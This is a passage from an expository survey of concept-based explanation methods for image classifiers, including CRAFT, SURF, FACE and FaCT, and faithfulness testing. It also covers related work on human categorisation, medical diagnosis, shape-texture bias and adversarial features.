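People can also agree on a name that doesn't fit. The pictures that activate a concept most strongly are a small and unusual sample, and they may share several features. The animal classifier's "grass" vector could respond to grass, to anything green or to any fine texture, and a patch of grass fits all three descriptions. A picture of a green carpet would help to tell these apart, but the examples won't include one if the training pictures show only animals outdoors. Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts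 are hard to label and that this invites confirmation bias, in which people see what they expected to find.

Programs can also name the concepts. Some compare a unit's responses with labelled regions, as Network Dissection does, and others generate a description of the regions where the unit responds most. This saves labour and makes naming consistent, but the program relies on the same unusual sample as a person would.

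### Starting from the names

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names before finding the directions. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. To estimate where each phrase applies, a program marks 49 places in the picture, one at a time, with a small red circle, and CLIP scores how well each marked picture matches the phrase.

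These scores form a table S with a row for every place in every picture and a column for every phrase. CRAFT learns both tables in its factorisation, but language-anchored decomposition keeps S fixed and learns only the directions W:

A ≈ SWᵀ

For a new picture, the program keeps W fixed and works out the amount of each concept from the classifier's own activations, so it does not need CLIP.

Fixing S removes much of the freedom that allowed two dictionaries to fit the same data. If no phrase's scores are a combination of the others', only one W minimises the error. Each direction also keeps its name. In pictures of electric guitars, the concept "maple neck" marked the neck each time, while the leading unnamed concept from another factorisation method marked a different part in each picture.

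A language model now chooses the concepts from the name of the class, without access to the classifier. It might suggest jerseys for "basketball", but it is unlikely to suggest a hospital tag for a class of x-rays. The method can therefore miss unexpected concepts that the classifier uses, which discovery was partly meant to find.

As in a label-free bottleneck, CLIP's consistent mistakes can carry over, so a direction called "pointy ears" may respond to cats in general. Akash and colleagues reply that the classifier's activations determine which concepts are kept, and they show that the amounts change considerably when the program fits them to those activations. They also found that learning S freely instead of fixing it made the concepts much less necessary to the output. Both results suggest that the phrases guide the method towards directions the classifier uses, but neither tests whether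 each direction matches its phrase, which for "pointy ears" would require pictures of cats with folded ears.

### Maps for single concepts

Several methods draw a separate map for each concept to show where it is in the picture. CRAFT calculates how the amount of a concept would change with each pixel. Fel, Picard and colleagues used it on a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a network had labelled "shovel". An ordinary attribution map marked a region but didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT's maps marked the ground as "dirt" and the astronaut's legs as "ski pants". It had found both concepts in pictures labelled "shovel", which often show people clearing snow.

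Concept relevance propagation, the method Achtibat and colleagues applied to the northern flicker, divides the logit backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. It follows only one filter's share to produce the map for one concept. If a logit of 5 consists of 3 from a filter for dotted textures and 2 from a filter for dark eyes, the program can send only the 3 back to the pixels. The map then shows where the dots contributed, and the maps for all the filters add up to the ordinary map. The method needs no concept labels, but it treats single filters as concepts, and a person has to name them from example pictures.

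ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, begins with names and combines two maps. A language model suggests attributes for a class, and a segmentation program outlines them in the training pictures. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. It computes each concept vector as a difference between averages, comparing segments that show the attribute with segments that show other attributes. At each position in a new picture, it then calculates

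importance = presence of the concept × relevance to the class

where the relevance comes from the same backward division of the logit, counting only filters associated with the concept. Suppose "yellow beak" has a presence of 0.9 both at a grebe's beak and at some yellow reeds, and the relevance is 0.8 at the beak and 0.1 at the reeds. The importance is 0.72 at the beak and 0.09 at the reeds, so the map largely ignores the reeds. ConEx can draw these maps only for convolutional networks, because in vision transformers, another common design, activations do not correspond as closely to places in the picture.

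ConEx gives each concept a weight so that it can combine them into one map. The weight is the relative drop in the class's probability when ConEx blanks out the region where the concept is present, so a fall from 0.76 to 0.38 gives a weight of 0.5. But blanking out a beak removes both its colour and its shape, so "yellow beak" and "pointed beak" would get nearly the same weight even if the network used only one of them.

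## Whether discovered concepts account for the model's output

ConEx weights "yellow beak" by blanking out the beak and measuring how far the probability of "western grebe" falls. This is a small deletion test, which measures how the output changes when a concept is removed. Researchers can also test faithfulness without altering anything. They feed the concept scores into a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's output from those scores alone, and compare the prediction with the real output. The two kinds of test sometimes rank the same explanation methods in opposite orders.

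### Removing a concept

In a full deletion test, researchers remove concepts in order of importance and record the network's accuracy or the class's logit after each removal. A steep fall supports the explanation, because the network apparently needed the concepts that the method ranked highest. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) found that each discovery method it reviewed came with its own measure. ACE's test paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD's fills them with generated background, and CRAFT's sets the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilds the activation. Nobody had compared these measures, so a method's good score on its own test was little evidence of how it would do on another's.

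Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear what counts as removing a concept. Suppose a layer has two units, and the directions for "pointed beak" and "yellow beak" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A picture with an amount of 1 for each concept has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Setting the amount of "pointed beak" to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has a component of 0.6 along the "pointed beak" direction, so later layers can still respond to it. Subtracting the activation's whole component along "pointed beak" leaves (0, 0.8), but this also cuts the component along "yellow beak" from 1.6 to 0.64. The first procedure may remove too little and the second too much, so the same explanation can get different scores depending on which is used.

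Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything the network saw in training. A highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on a bird with a grey hole in its head, so the hole may cause a drop in accuracy rather than the missing beak. Kumar and Ahuja cite research in which people rigged a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on features it used for natural ones. More realistic deletions would require a good model of what natural inputs look like.

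They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and exclude them from their comparison. This seems too sweeping for a network's last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Removing a given amount of a concept there changes the logit by the same amount, however unusual the remaining activation is. The objection that deletion creates unnatural inputs matters most for damaged images and earlier layers, but what counts as removing a concept remains a question in every layer.

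### Surrogates that do the reader's work

Surrogates avoid both problems because they leave the image intact, but a powerful surrogate can make a poor explanation look good. The completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues, for instance, uses a small trained network to rebuild the activation. ICE, a forerunner of CRAFT that also uses non-negative factorisation, has a similar test that needs no extra training.

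A user sees neither reconstruction. The earlier example network answers "yes" when exactly one of two shapes is present. A trained surrogate can learn this rule and reproduce every answer, so the two concepts get a perfect score. But the user sees only that each shape has an importance of 0.5, and cannot work out from this that adding the second shape to the first changes the answer to "no".

Kumar and Ahuja therefore treat the surrogate as a stand-in for the calculation a reader does in their head, and want it to be as simple as possible. They also want it to use every part of the explanation. The tests for ICE and ConceptSHAP don't use the importance scores, so a method could show users arbitrary importances and still do just as well on the tests. Finally, they want the comparison to cover all classes, whereas the older tests covered only the predicted or correct one.

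### A surrogate that only adds

Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the arithmetic of the grebe table:

rebuilt logit of class i = sum over concepts k of (importance of k for class i) × (score of k in this picture)

No part of this formula needs training. It has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, apart from a constant for each class. If the weights for a class are (3, 4), one can treat them as a concept direction (0.6, 0.8) with an importance of 5. An activation of (1, 2) then has a concept score of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Multiplying this score by the importance gives 5 × 2.2 = 11, the same result as applying the original weights, 3 × 1 + 4 × 2.

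SURF reports two errors. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the real and rebuilt logits, over all pictures and classes. The probability error for one picture is

½ × sum over classes of |p − p̂|

where p is the network's probability for a class and p̂ is the probability computed from the rebuilt logits. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35. The differences are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5, so the error is 0.25. A quarter of the probability is in the wrong place, although both agree on the top class. A test that checked only the top class would record a perfect match, and a reader who wanted to know the runner-up would get the wrong answer.

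Kumar and Ahuja measure error in both logits and probabilities because each measure has a limitation. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. Probabilities run from 0 to 1 but depend mostly on the highest-scoring classes, so a surrogate can match them closely while getting the logits of other classes wrong.

### Random concepts as a check

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. Their test resembles the randomisation tests for saliency maps, but it checks the faithfulness measure instead of the explanation method. They further trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on Caltech-101, which contains photographs of 101 kinds of object. The best explanation was the network's own last layer, with one concept direction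 per class. They then replaced the concept importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the directions as well. The table gives each surrogate's probability error and, in brackets, the share of pictures for which its top class matched the network's.

| Surrogate | Network's own last layer | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |
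| ICE's test | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |

ICE's test did not detect the random importances. ConceptSHAP's test, which uses a trained surrogate, scored completely random concepts far above the network's own weights. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly.

The check favours SURF somewhat. SURF's zero error in the first column is guaranteed because its surrogate is then identical to the network's last layer. ConceptSHAP's surrogate had to rebuild an activation from a single concept score per class, although Yeh and colleagues designed it to use many concepts together, and it may have trained badly under these conditions. ICE's design does not take the importances into account, a flaw that better training could not fix.

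The middle column also shows that a surrogate can match the network's top class even when its probabilities are far off. With random importances between 0 and 1, the rebuilt logits were probably much too small, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal, but the right class can still be slightly ahead of the other 100. If the network gives its top class a probability of about 0.9, a surrogate that gives every class the same probability has an error of about 0.89, close to most of the bad scores in the table.

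### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. Besides the methods already described, they included CDISCO, which finds directions with a singular value decomposition, a technique related to PCA. The last column gives the rank correlation between the real and rebuilt outputs, which is 1 when all 101 classes are in the same order in both.

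| Method | Top class matches | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |

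ICE's concepts identified the right top class in almost every picture, but on average they misplaced about 63 per cent of the probability. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the completely random explanation. The sparse autoencoder was clearly the best, but its error of 0.195 is still substantial.

The ranking was only partly the same on other networks. The autoencoder again had the lowest probability error on InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567), but on VGG11 it matched the top class in only 62 per cent of pictures, compared with 94 per cent for ICE. On a network that predicts facial attributes such as hair colour, MCD got 96.6 per cent of the attributes right and the autoencoder 81.9 per cent. On a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

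Kumar and Ahuja conclude from these results that none of the methods is faithful. They suggest this is because most of the methods learn concepts for one class at a time, from pictures of that class, and because most do not aim to reproduce the logits. MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce the logits exactly, but only by including the remainder that no concept covers. Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero because a user could not interpret it.

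### How far the benchmark reaches

The limit of five concepts could explain some of the errors, since ICE normally uses 10 and CRAFT 25. Kumar and Ahuja tested this by increasing the number. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two errors, so more concepts would not have fixed their results. HU-MCD had done better than MCD on an earlier deletion test, but by SURF's errors it was better only when both had few concepts.

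A more serious handicap for CRAFT is that it learns concepts separately for each class. To rebuild the full output for a photograph of a chair, SURF needs a logit for every class, including "panda". CRAFT learns its panda concepts from pictures that the network labels "panda", and they were not designed to represent chairs. In each picture, 100 of the 101 logits come from concepts learned on other classes. An autoencoder avoids this problem by learning one set of concepts from all the pictures. Much of CRAFT's error is irrelevant to a user who only wants to know what the network responds to within pictures of pandas, but the other logits matter to a user who wants to know why the network chose "panda" over "koala".

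Kumar and Ahuja also multiply concept scores by importances, even for methods whose importances were not designed as weights. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. For the output Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. When both concepts are fully present, the real output is 4, but multiplying by the indices gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The explanation identifies both concepts and ranks them correctly, but SURF still assigns it a large error. For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja derived the importances from the network's weights, which probably accounts for part of these methods' lead.

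A low score in the benchmark can therefore mean that the numbers shown to users don't add up to the output, even if the concepts are right. This is still a fault, because people will read the explanation as a sum. But showing each concept's contribution to the logit may be enough to fix it, and anyone can compute that contribution exactly in the last layer once the directions are known.

SURF applies only to this last layer, because the path from earlier layers to the output is not linear. The last layer is also the part of the network that least needs explaining, since its weights can be read directly. A perfect score also doesn't show whether the concepts mean anything to people. The explanation with zero error in the randomisation check had one concept per class, so it would explain a "grebe" classification by saying that the picture scores high on the network's own direction for "grebe".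 Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a test of interpretability.

### Tying concepts to predictions

One response is to make the search for concepts depend on the output from the start. CRAFT instead chooses concepts to reconstruct activations, and a small error in the activation can have a large effect on the prediction. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 30 × (a₁ − a₂). The activation (1, 1) gives each class a probability of 50 per cent. If the concepts reconstruct it as (1.05, 0.95), each number is off by only 0.05, but the logits now differ by 3 and the probabilities become 95 and 5 per cent.

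Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for such changes to CRAFT's factorisation. Their method minimises

½ × |A − UWᵀ|² + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

where A holds the activations, U the amounts of each concept and W the concept directions. The network's probabilities are p for the original activations and q for the rebuilt ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × log(p / q), which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. The number λ sets how much the predictions count.

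The divergence also limits the probability error. By Pinsker's inequality, half the sum of |p − q| over the classes is at most √(KL / 2). The table shows the divergence for three methods with 25 concepts each. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

| Pictures and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
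| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE had the lowest divergence every time, as expected, since it is the only method that minimises it. The gain over CRAFT was small in the first row, where the guaranteed bound on the probability error falls only from 0.35 to 0.33. On CelebA, which has four classes, the bound falls to about 0.10. For pictures of trains that the network had classified correctly, the label stayed the same after CRAFT's reconstruction only 40 per cent of the time, but it always did after FACE's. However, FACE reconstructs the activations less accurately than ICE, and its λ needs tuning for each dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a λ of 1,000 or more made the concepts perform much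 worse on deletion tests, while on CelebA values up to about 100,000 helped.

FACE sometimes also highlights different features from CRAFT. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, whereas FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take these differences as a sign of what the network relies on. They support this with deletion tests, in which FACE scored 0.891 on ImageNet with ResNet-34, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. However, such tests share the weaknesses that Kumar and Ahuja describe.

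The penalty also can't determine which concepts are right. Two dictionaries that rebuild the same activation produce the same prediction and so incur the same penalty, even if one contains "red" and "round" and the other contains two mixtures of them. FACE is an improvement because it rules out concepts that lose information the classifier needs, but many different sets of concepts may remain. Like CRAFT, it handles one class at a time, and Bhusal and colleagues have not tested whether people find its concepts easier or harder to understand.

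### Building the concepts into the network

A more radical response is to change the classifier so that its concepts add up to its output by construction. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a network and passes only the reconstructed activation to the later layers, so everything that reaches the output goes through the concepts. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, FaCT needs no list of concepts, because the autoencoder learns them without labels.

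The other ingredient is a B-cos network, whose layers have no added constants. For an input x, a unit with weights w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the input points in the direction of the weights. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the unit gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. One can read this as an ordinary weighted sum with the weights (0.6, 0), which hold for this input only. A chain of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum for each input. The program can therefore split every logit exactly into contributions from concepts, and every concept's activation into contributions from pixels. For a picture of a school bus, an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the logit.

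FaCT shares concepts between classes, which makes classes easier to compare than with CRAFT's separate list for each class. When a FaCT network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", the concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. An ordinary attribution map for either class did not show why the network had confused the two.

Adding the autoencoder reduces accuracy and speed only modestly. On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy compared with the same B-cos network without the autoencoder. Processing 50,000 pictures took 108 to 112 seconds instead of 104. To measure whether a concept marks similar things in different pictures, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the marked regions using features from DINOv2. In one layer, this consistency score was 0.39 for FaCT's concepts and 0.11 for the network's own units.

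The larger drawback is that FaCT explains its own outputs, not those of a classifier someone already has. The classifier's owner has to switch to a B-cos network and accept that the autoencoder changes the outputs. The dictionaries are also very large, with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts per layer, and people can't make sense of some of the concepts. Automatic names don't always help, as when a labelling program called the concept for limbs "flexible".

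Contributions that sum exactly to the output also don't necessarily show how much each input matters. In the example with x = (3, 4), the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But if the second input were 0, the angle between x and w would be zero and the output would rise to 3. An input with no contribution can therefore have a large effect on the output, because it affects the weights that the other inputs get. A user who wants to know what the output would be without a concept still has to remove the concept and recompute the output.

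In deletion tests by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, removing concepts in order of the contributions computed by FaCT lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices. In early layers, accuracy collapsed after they removed only a few concepts. These concepts were active in every picture and probably represent something like the average activation. Such a concept is necessary for every label, so it ranks high on a deletion test, but it can't explain why the network chose one label over another. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, although FaCT's order still did best.

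### Why the criteria disagree

Some of the disagreement between tests would remain even if every test worked perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate this for attribution scores and for explanations that select a few parts of the input. In their example, a model with four features gives an input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importances to the features, and each gets the best result on one criterion:

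| Importances of the four features | Average squared error in predicting the four drops | Score if only the top two features remain | Drop if the top two features are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **7** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | **19** |

The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But its two leading features are nearly useless without the others, and removing both does less damage than removing the third and fourth. The calculations are all correct, but the features interact, so those that matter most when removed one at a time may not matter most when used alone or removed in pairs.

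Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published criteria from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what kind of change counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but does not specify what that claim is. The criterion therefore has to be chosen according to how the explanation will be used.

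Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The split is therefore a defensible way to divide responsibility for the score but a poor guide to what the applicant should do. For example, if the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

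The analysis does not cover concepts, but the same reasoning applies to them. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier would still recognise grebes without reeds needs a test that removes reeds. If she wants to know whether her list of concepts has left something out, she needs a surrogate simple enough that its success in predicting the model's output depends on the concepts rather than on its own complexity. Kumar and Ahuja's case against deletion is therefore partly a case for asking a different question. This reply is weaker against their randomisation check, because it is hard to think of a purpose for which random concepts should score better than the network's own weights.

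## Whether people and networks form the same concepts

Concepts that predict a network's output well can still be unlike the ones people use. The claim that concept-based explanations match human thinking assumes both that people recognise things by adding up concepts and that a network's concepts resemble theirs. Most psychological theories of how people form categories do not describe a weighted list of concepts.

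### How people sort things into categories

The oldest account of categories is that each one has a definition. A triangle has three straight sides, and no triangle is more of a triangle than another. But in the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of everyday categories better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they confirm more quickly that a robin is a bird. According to prototype theory, which grew out of her work, people remember a summary of a category's typical features and compare new things with it.

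Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people store individual examples instead of a summary. In the version of this exemplar theory that Nosofsky published in 1986, the probability that someone puts a new item x into category A is

P(A) = Σ over examples a in A of exp(−c × d(x, a)) / Σ over all examples e of exp(−c × d(x, e))

Here d is the distance between two items, which depends on how much attention the person gives each feature, and c sets how fast similarity fades with distance. Suppose a birder remembers two grebes, at distances of 1 and 2 from the bird in front of her, and two albatrosses, at distances of 2 and 3. With c = 1, the four similarities are 0.37, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.05, and the probability of "grebe" is 0.73. With c = 3, the closest example accounts for almost all of the total similarity, and the probability rises to 0.95.

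Murphy and Medin objected in 1985 that both accounts take similarity for granted. Any two things share countless features, so their similarity depends on which features count, and Murphy and Medin argued that people's background theories determine this. In their example, someone who sees a guest jump into a swimming pool fully dressed concludes that the guest is drunk, although nobody's list of features for "drunk" includes jumping into pools.

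A weighted list of concepts corresponds to prototype theory. Let x be a bird's concept scores, g the average scores of grebes and a those of albatrosses. The bird is closer to the grebe prototype if this difference is positive:

|x − a|² − |x − g|² = 2(g − a) · x + |a|² − |g|²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, like the last layer of a concept bottleneck model. If the scores for white neck and red eye average (0.9, 0.9) for grebes and (0.9, 0.1) for albatrosses, the difference is 1.6 × red eye − 0.8. The white neck score cancels because its average is the same for both birds.

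Remembered examples can separate some categories that such a sum cannot. For example, one species of duck might have large, dark males and small, pale females, while another has small, dark males and large, pale females. The averages are the same for both species, so their prototypes are identical. No weighted sum of size and darkness can separate them either, because the scores of the two sexes add up to the same total in both species. But if a birder remembers one duck of each sex from each species, the exemplar formula gives a large, dark duck a 0.79 probability of being classified correctly, with size and darkness each coded as 0 or 1 and c set to 2. A developer could add "large and dark" to the list of concepts, but would first have to notice that the combination matters.

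Psychologists still disagree about which theory is right, and people may well categorise differently depending on the task. The same theories have competed in medicine. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes proposals that doctors remember diseases as prototypes, earlier patients, or scripts.

### Networks that point to remembered parts

Some networks resemble exemplar theory more than a list does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It needs class labels but no concept labels. It classifies a new picture in these steps:

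1. Compute the activation of a late layer, which has one list of numbers for each patch of the picture.
2. For every stored part, find the patch with the smallest squared distance d.
3. Convert the distance into a similarity, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
4. Multiply each similarity by a weight for the class and add up the results to get the logit.

A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of about 1.10, and a distance of 4 gives 0.22. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the resulting explanation is that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of particular clay-coloured sparrows. During training, the program moves every stored part to the nearest patch from a training picture of its class. The parts are called prototypes, but this makes them closer to exemplars than to prototypes in Rosch's sense. They are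 only fragments, though, and the network stores far fewer of them than exemplar theory supposes people store.

A network can imitate exemplar-based reasoning by showing that one image patch "looks like" another, without judging similarity as a person does. The network measures distance between activations, while the user sees two patches and has to guess what they have in common. The same stripe of feathers could match in colour, texture or shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a measure of how much each of these properties affects the match. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) criticises such networks for often storing several parts that show much the same thing.

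### Doctors who recognise before they reason

Medicine is a good field for testing whether experts rely on lists, because medical students learn lists of signs. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues describe an "independent cues" view that people become experts mainly by learning which signs characterise a disease and which best distinguish it from others. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model for knee x-rays works on the same principle.

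Doctors also seem to diagnose skin disorders partly by their similarity to particular cases they have seen. *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments with medical residents and general practitioners. An earlier case of the same disease helped them more if it looked similar to the new one. If the earlier case had only brought the disease to mind, its appearance should not have mattered. The options always included the right answer, so forgetting a disease's name could not by itself explain the doctors' errors. The effect was still present two weeks later. It also did not depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for given alternatives before choosing, which suggests that deliberate reasoning does not eliminate it.

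*The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that similarity to a particular earlier case accounts for about 30 per cent of diagnosis in dermatology. Experts' mistakes also suggest that they rely on such similarity. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts made a significant proportion of their errors on slides that residents found relatively easy. Such errors should be rare if experts have mastered increasingly complex rules, but quick pattern recognition could produce them when a case happens to resemble an earlier patient with another disease.

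Doctors have explicit rules, such as the ABCD guideline for melanoma, which lists asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter above about six millimetres. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* cites research suggesting that such rules are not very effective, and notes that different types of lesion can share these features. In its own experiment, people without medical training rated the similarity of skin lesions before and after learning ten categories. The training changed which lesions looked alike to them. Perceived similarity therefore depends partly on the categories a person has learned, and two people with different training may disagree about what looks alike.

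This research does not rule out that experts also use features. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found signs of both similarity-based and analytic reasoning in 12 medical students who had not yet begun clinical work. The students did better with a similarity-based strategy, while residents did better with an analytic one. Dore, Brooks and colleagues, in *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis*, add that experience can also affect diagnosis through single features, as when one sign looks just like the same sign in an earlier patient. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that only a few studies, with modest samples, have tested this kind of reasoning in medicine. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that people classify only by listing concepts, but too limited to show how often they classify that way.

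### Reasons that people give afterwards

If people often recognise things by similarity, they may come up with their reasons afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson described a well-known example in 1977. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

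The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons that did not cause their choice, but not that they usually do. A birder who mentions the red eye may be right about what she used, and one could test this by showing her photographs with the eye covered.

Miller drew a more favourable conclusion for concepts in a 2019 review of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. People who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect a few selected causes, not all of them. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. That answer is conceptual and contrastive, and it would be helpful even if the person giving it had recognised the spider at a glance.

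Chen and colleagues' claim for their network fits this defence. They compare its reasoning to the way ornithologists and physicians "would explain to people" how to classify images, which is a claim about how experts explain rather than how they recognise. This is a reasonable case for using concepts to communicate explanations. It does not support long lists, however, since a table of 112 attributes and their weights is neither selective nor contrastive. Defending concepts this way also means giving up the stronger argument that concept-based explanations are trustworthy because people decide by concepts. A network's explanations could take the same form as people's and be just as wrong about the reasons for its decisions. With a network, though, researchers can check the explanations by changing its activations.

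### Shape and texture

The assumption could also fail because of the network. "Long neck" refers to a shape, but a network might detect the neck by its feathers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether shape or texture determines how an image is classified when the two conflict. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

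When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.1 per cent for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and between 17 and 43 per cent for three other networks. Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on photographs that a program had repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped. This raised its preference for shape to 81 per cent and made it more robust to most kinds of distortion. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the original training pictures, in which texture alone was often enough to get the label right.

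Many researchers took this as the standard account of how networks differ from people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found faults in the test. The added texture kept some colour and outlines of its source object and also covered the background, so a network had much more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also point out that the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict may not be the one it depends on in ordinary pictures.

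They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. Twenty people and several networks classified 800 pictures in 16 categories. Smoothing away the texture left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 80 per cent of its original accuracy. Cutting the pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left it with 83 per cent. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The same network with modern training kept 62 per cent, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent.

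These results suggest that older networks relied mostly on the shapes of small parts, and that newer ones are closer to people. But shuffling also creates straight seams that photographs don't have, so some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the pictures, which is also a problem with deletion tests. The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because a network can favor texture when it conflicts with shape and still classify images when texture is missing. In either case, a user can't tell from a concept's name alone which of these cues produced its score.

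### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use patterns people do not notice, as well as visible features such as shape, texture and colour. An adversarial example is a picture with changes that are too small for a person to see but make a network give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that these changes alter real evidence that is invisible to people, whereas many researchers had regarded the wrong labels as a malfunction.

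They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

so that on average it points towards the right class. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ:

E[min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

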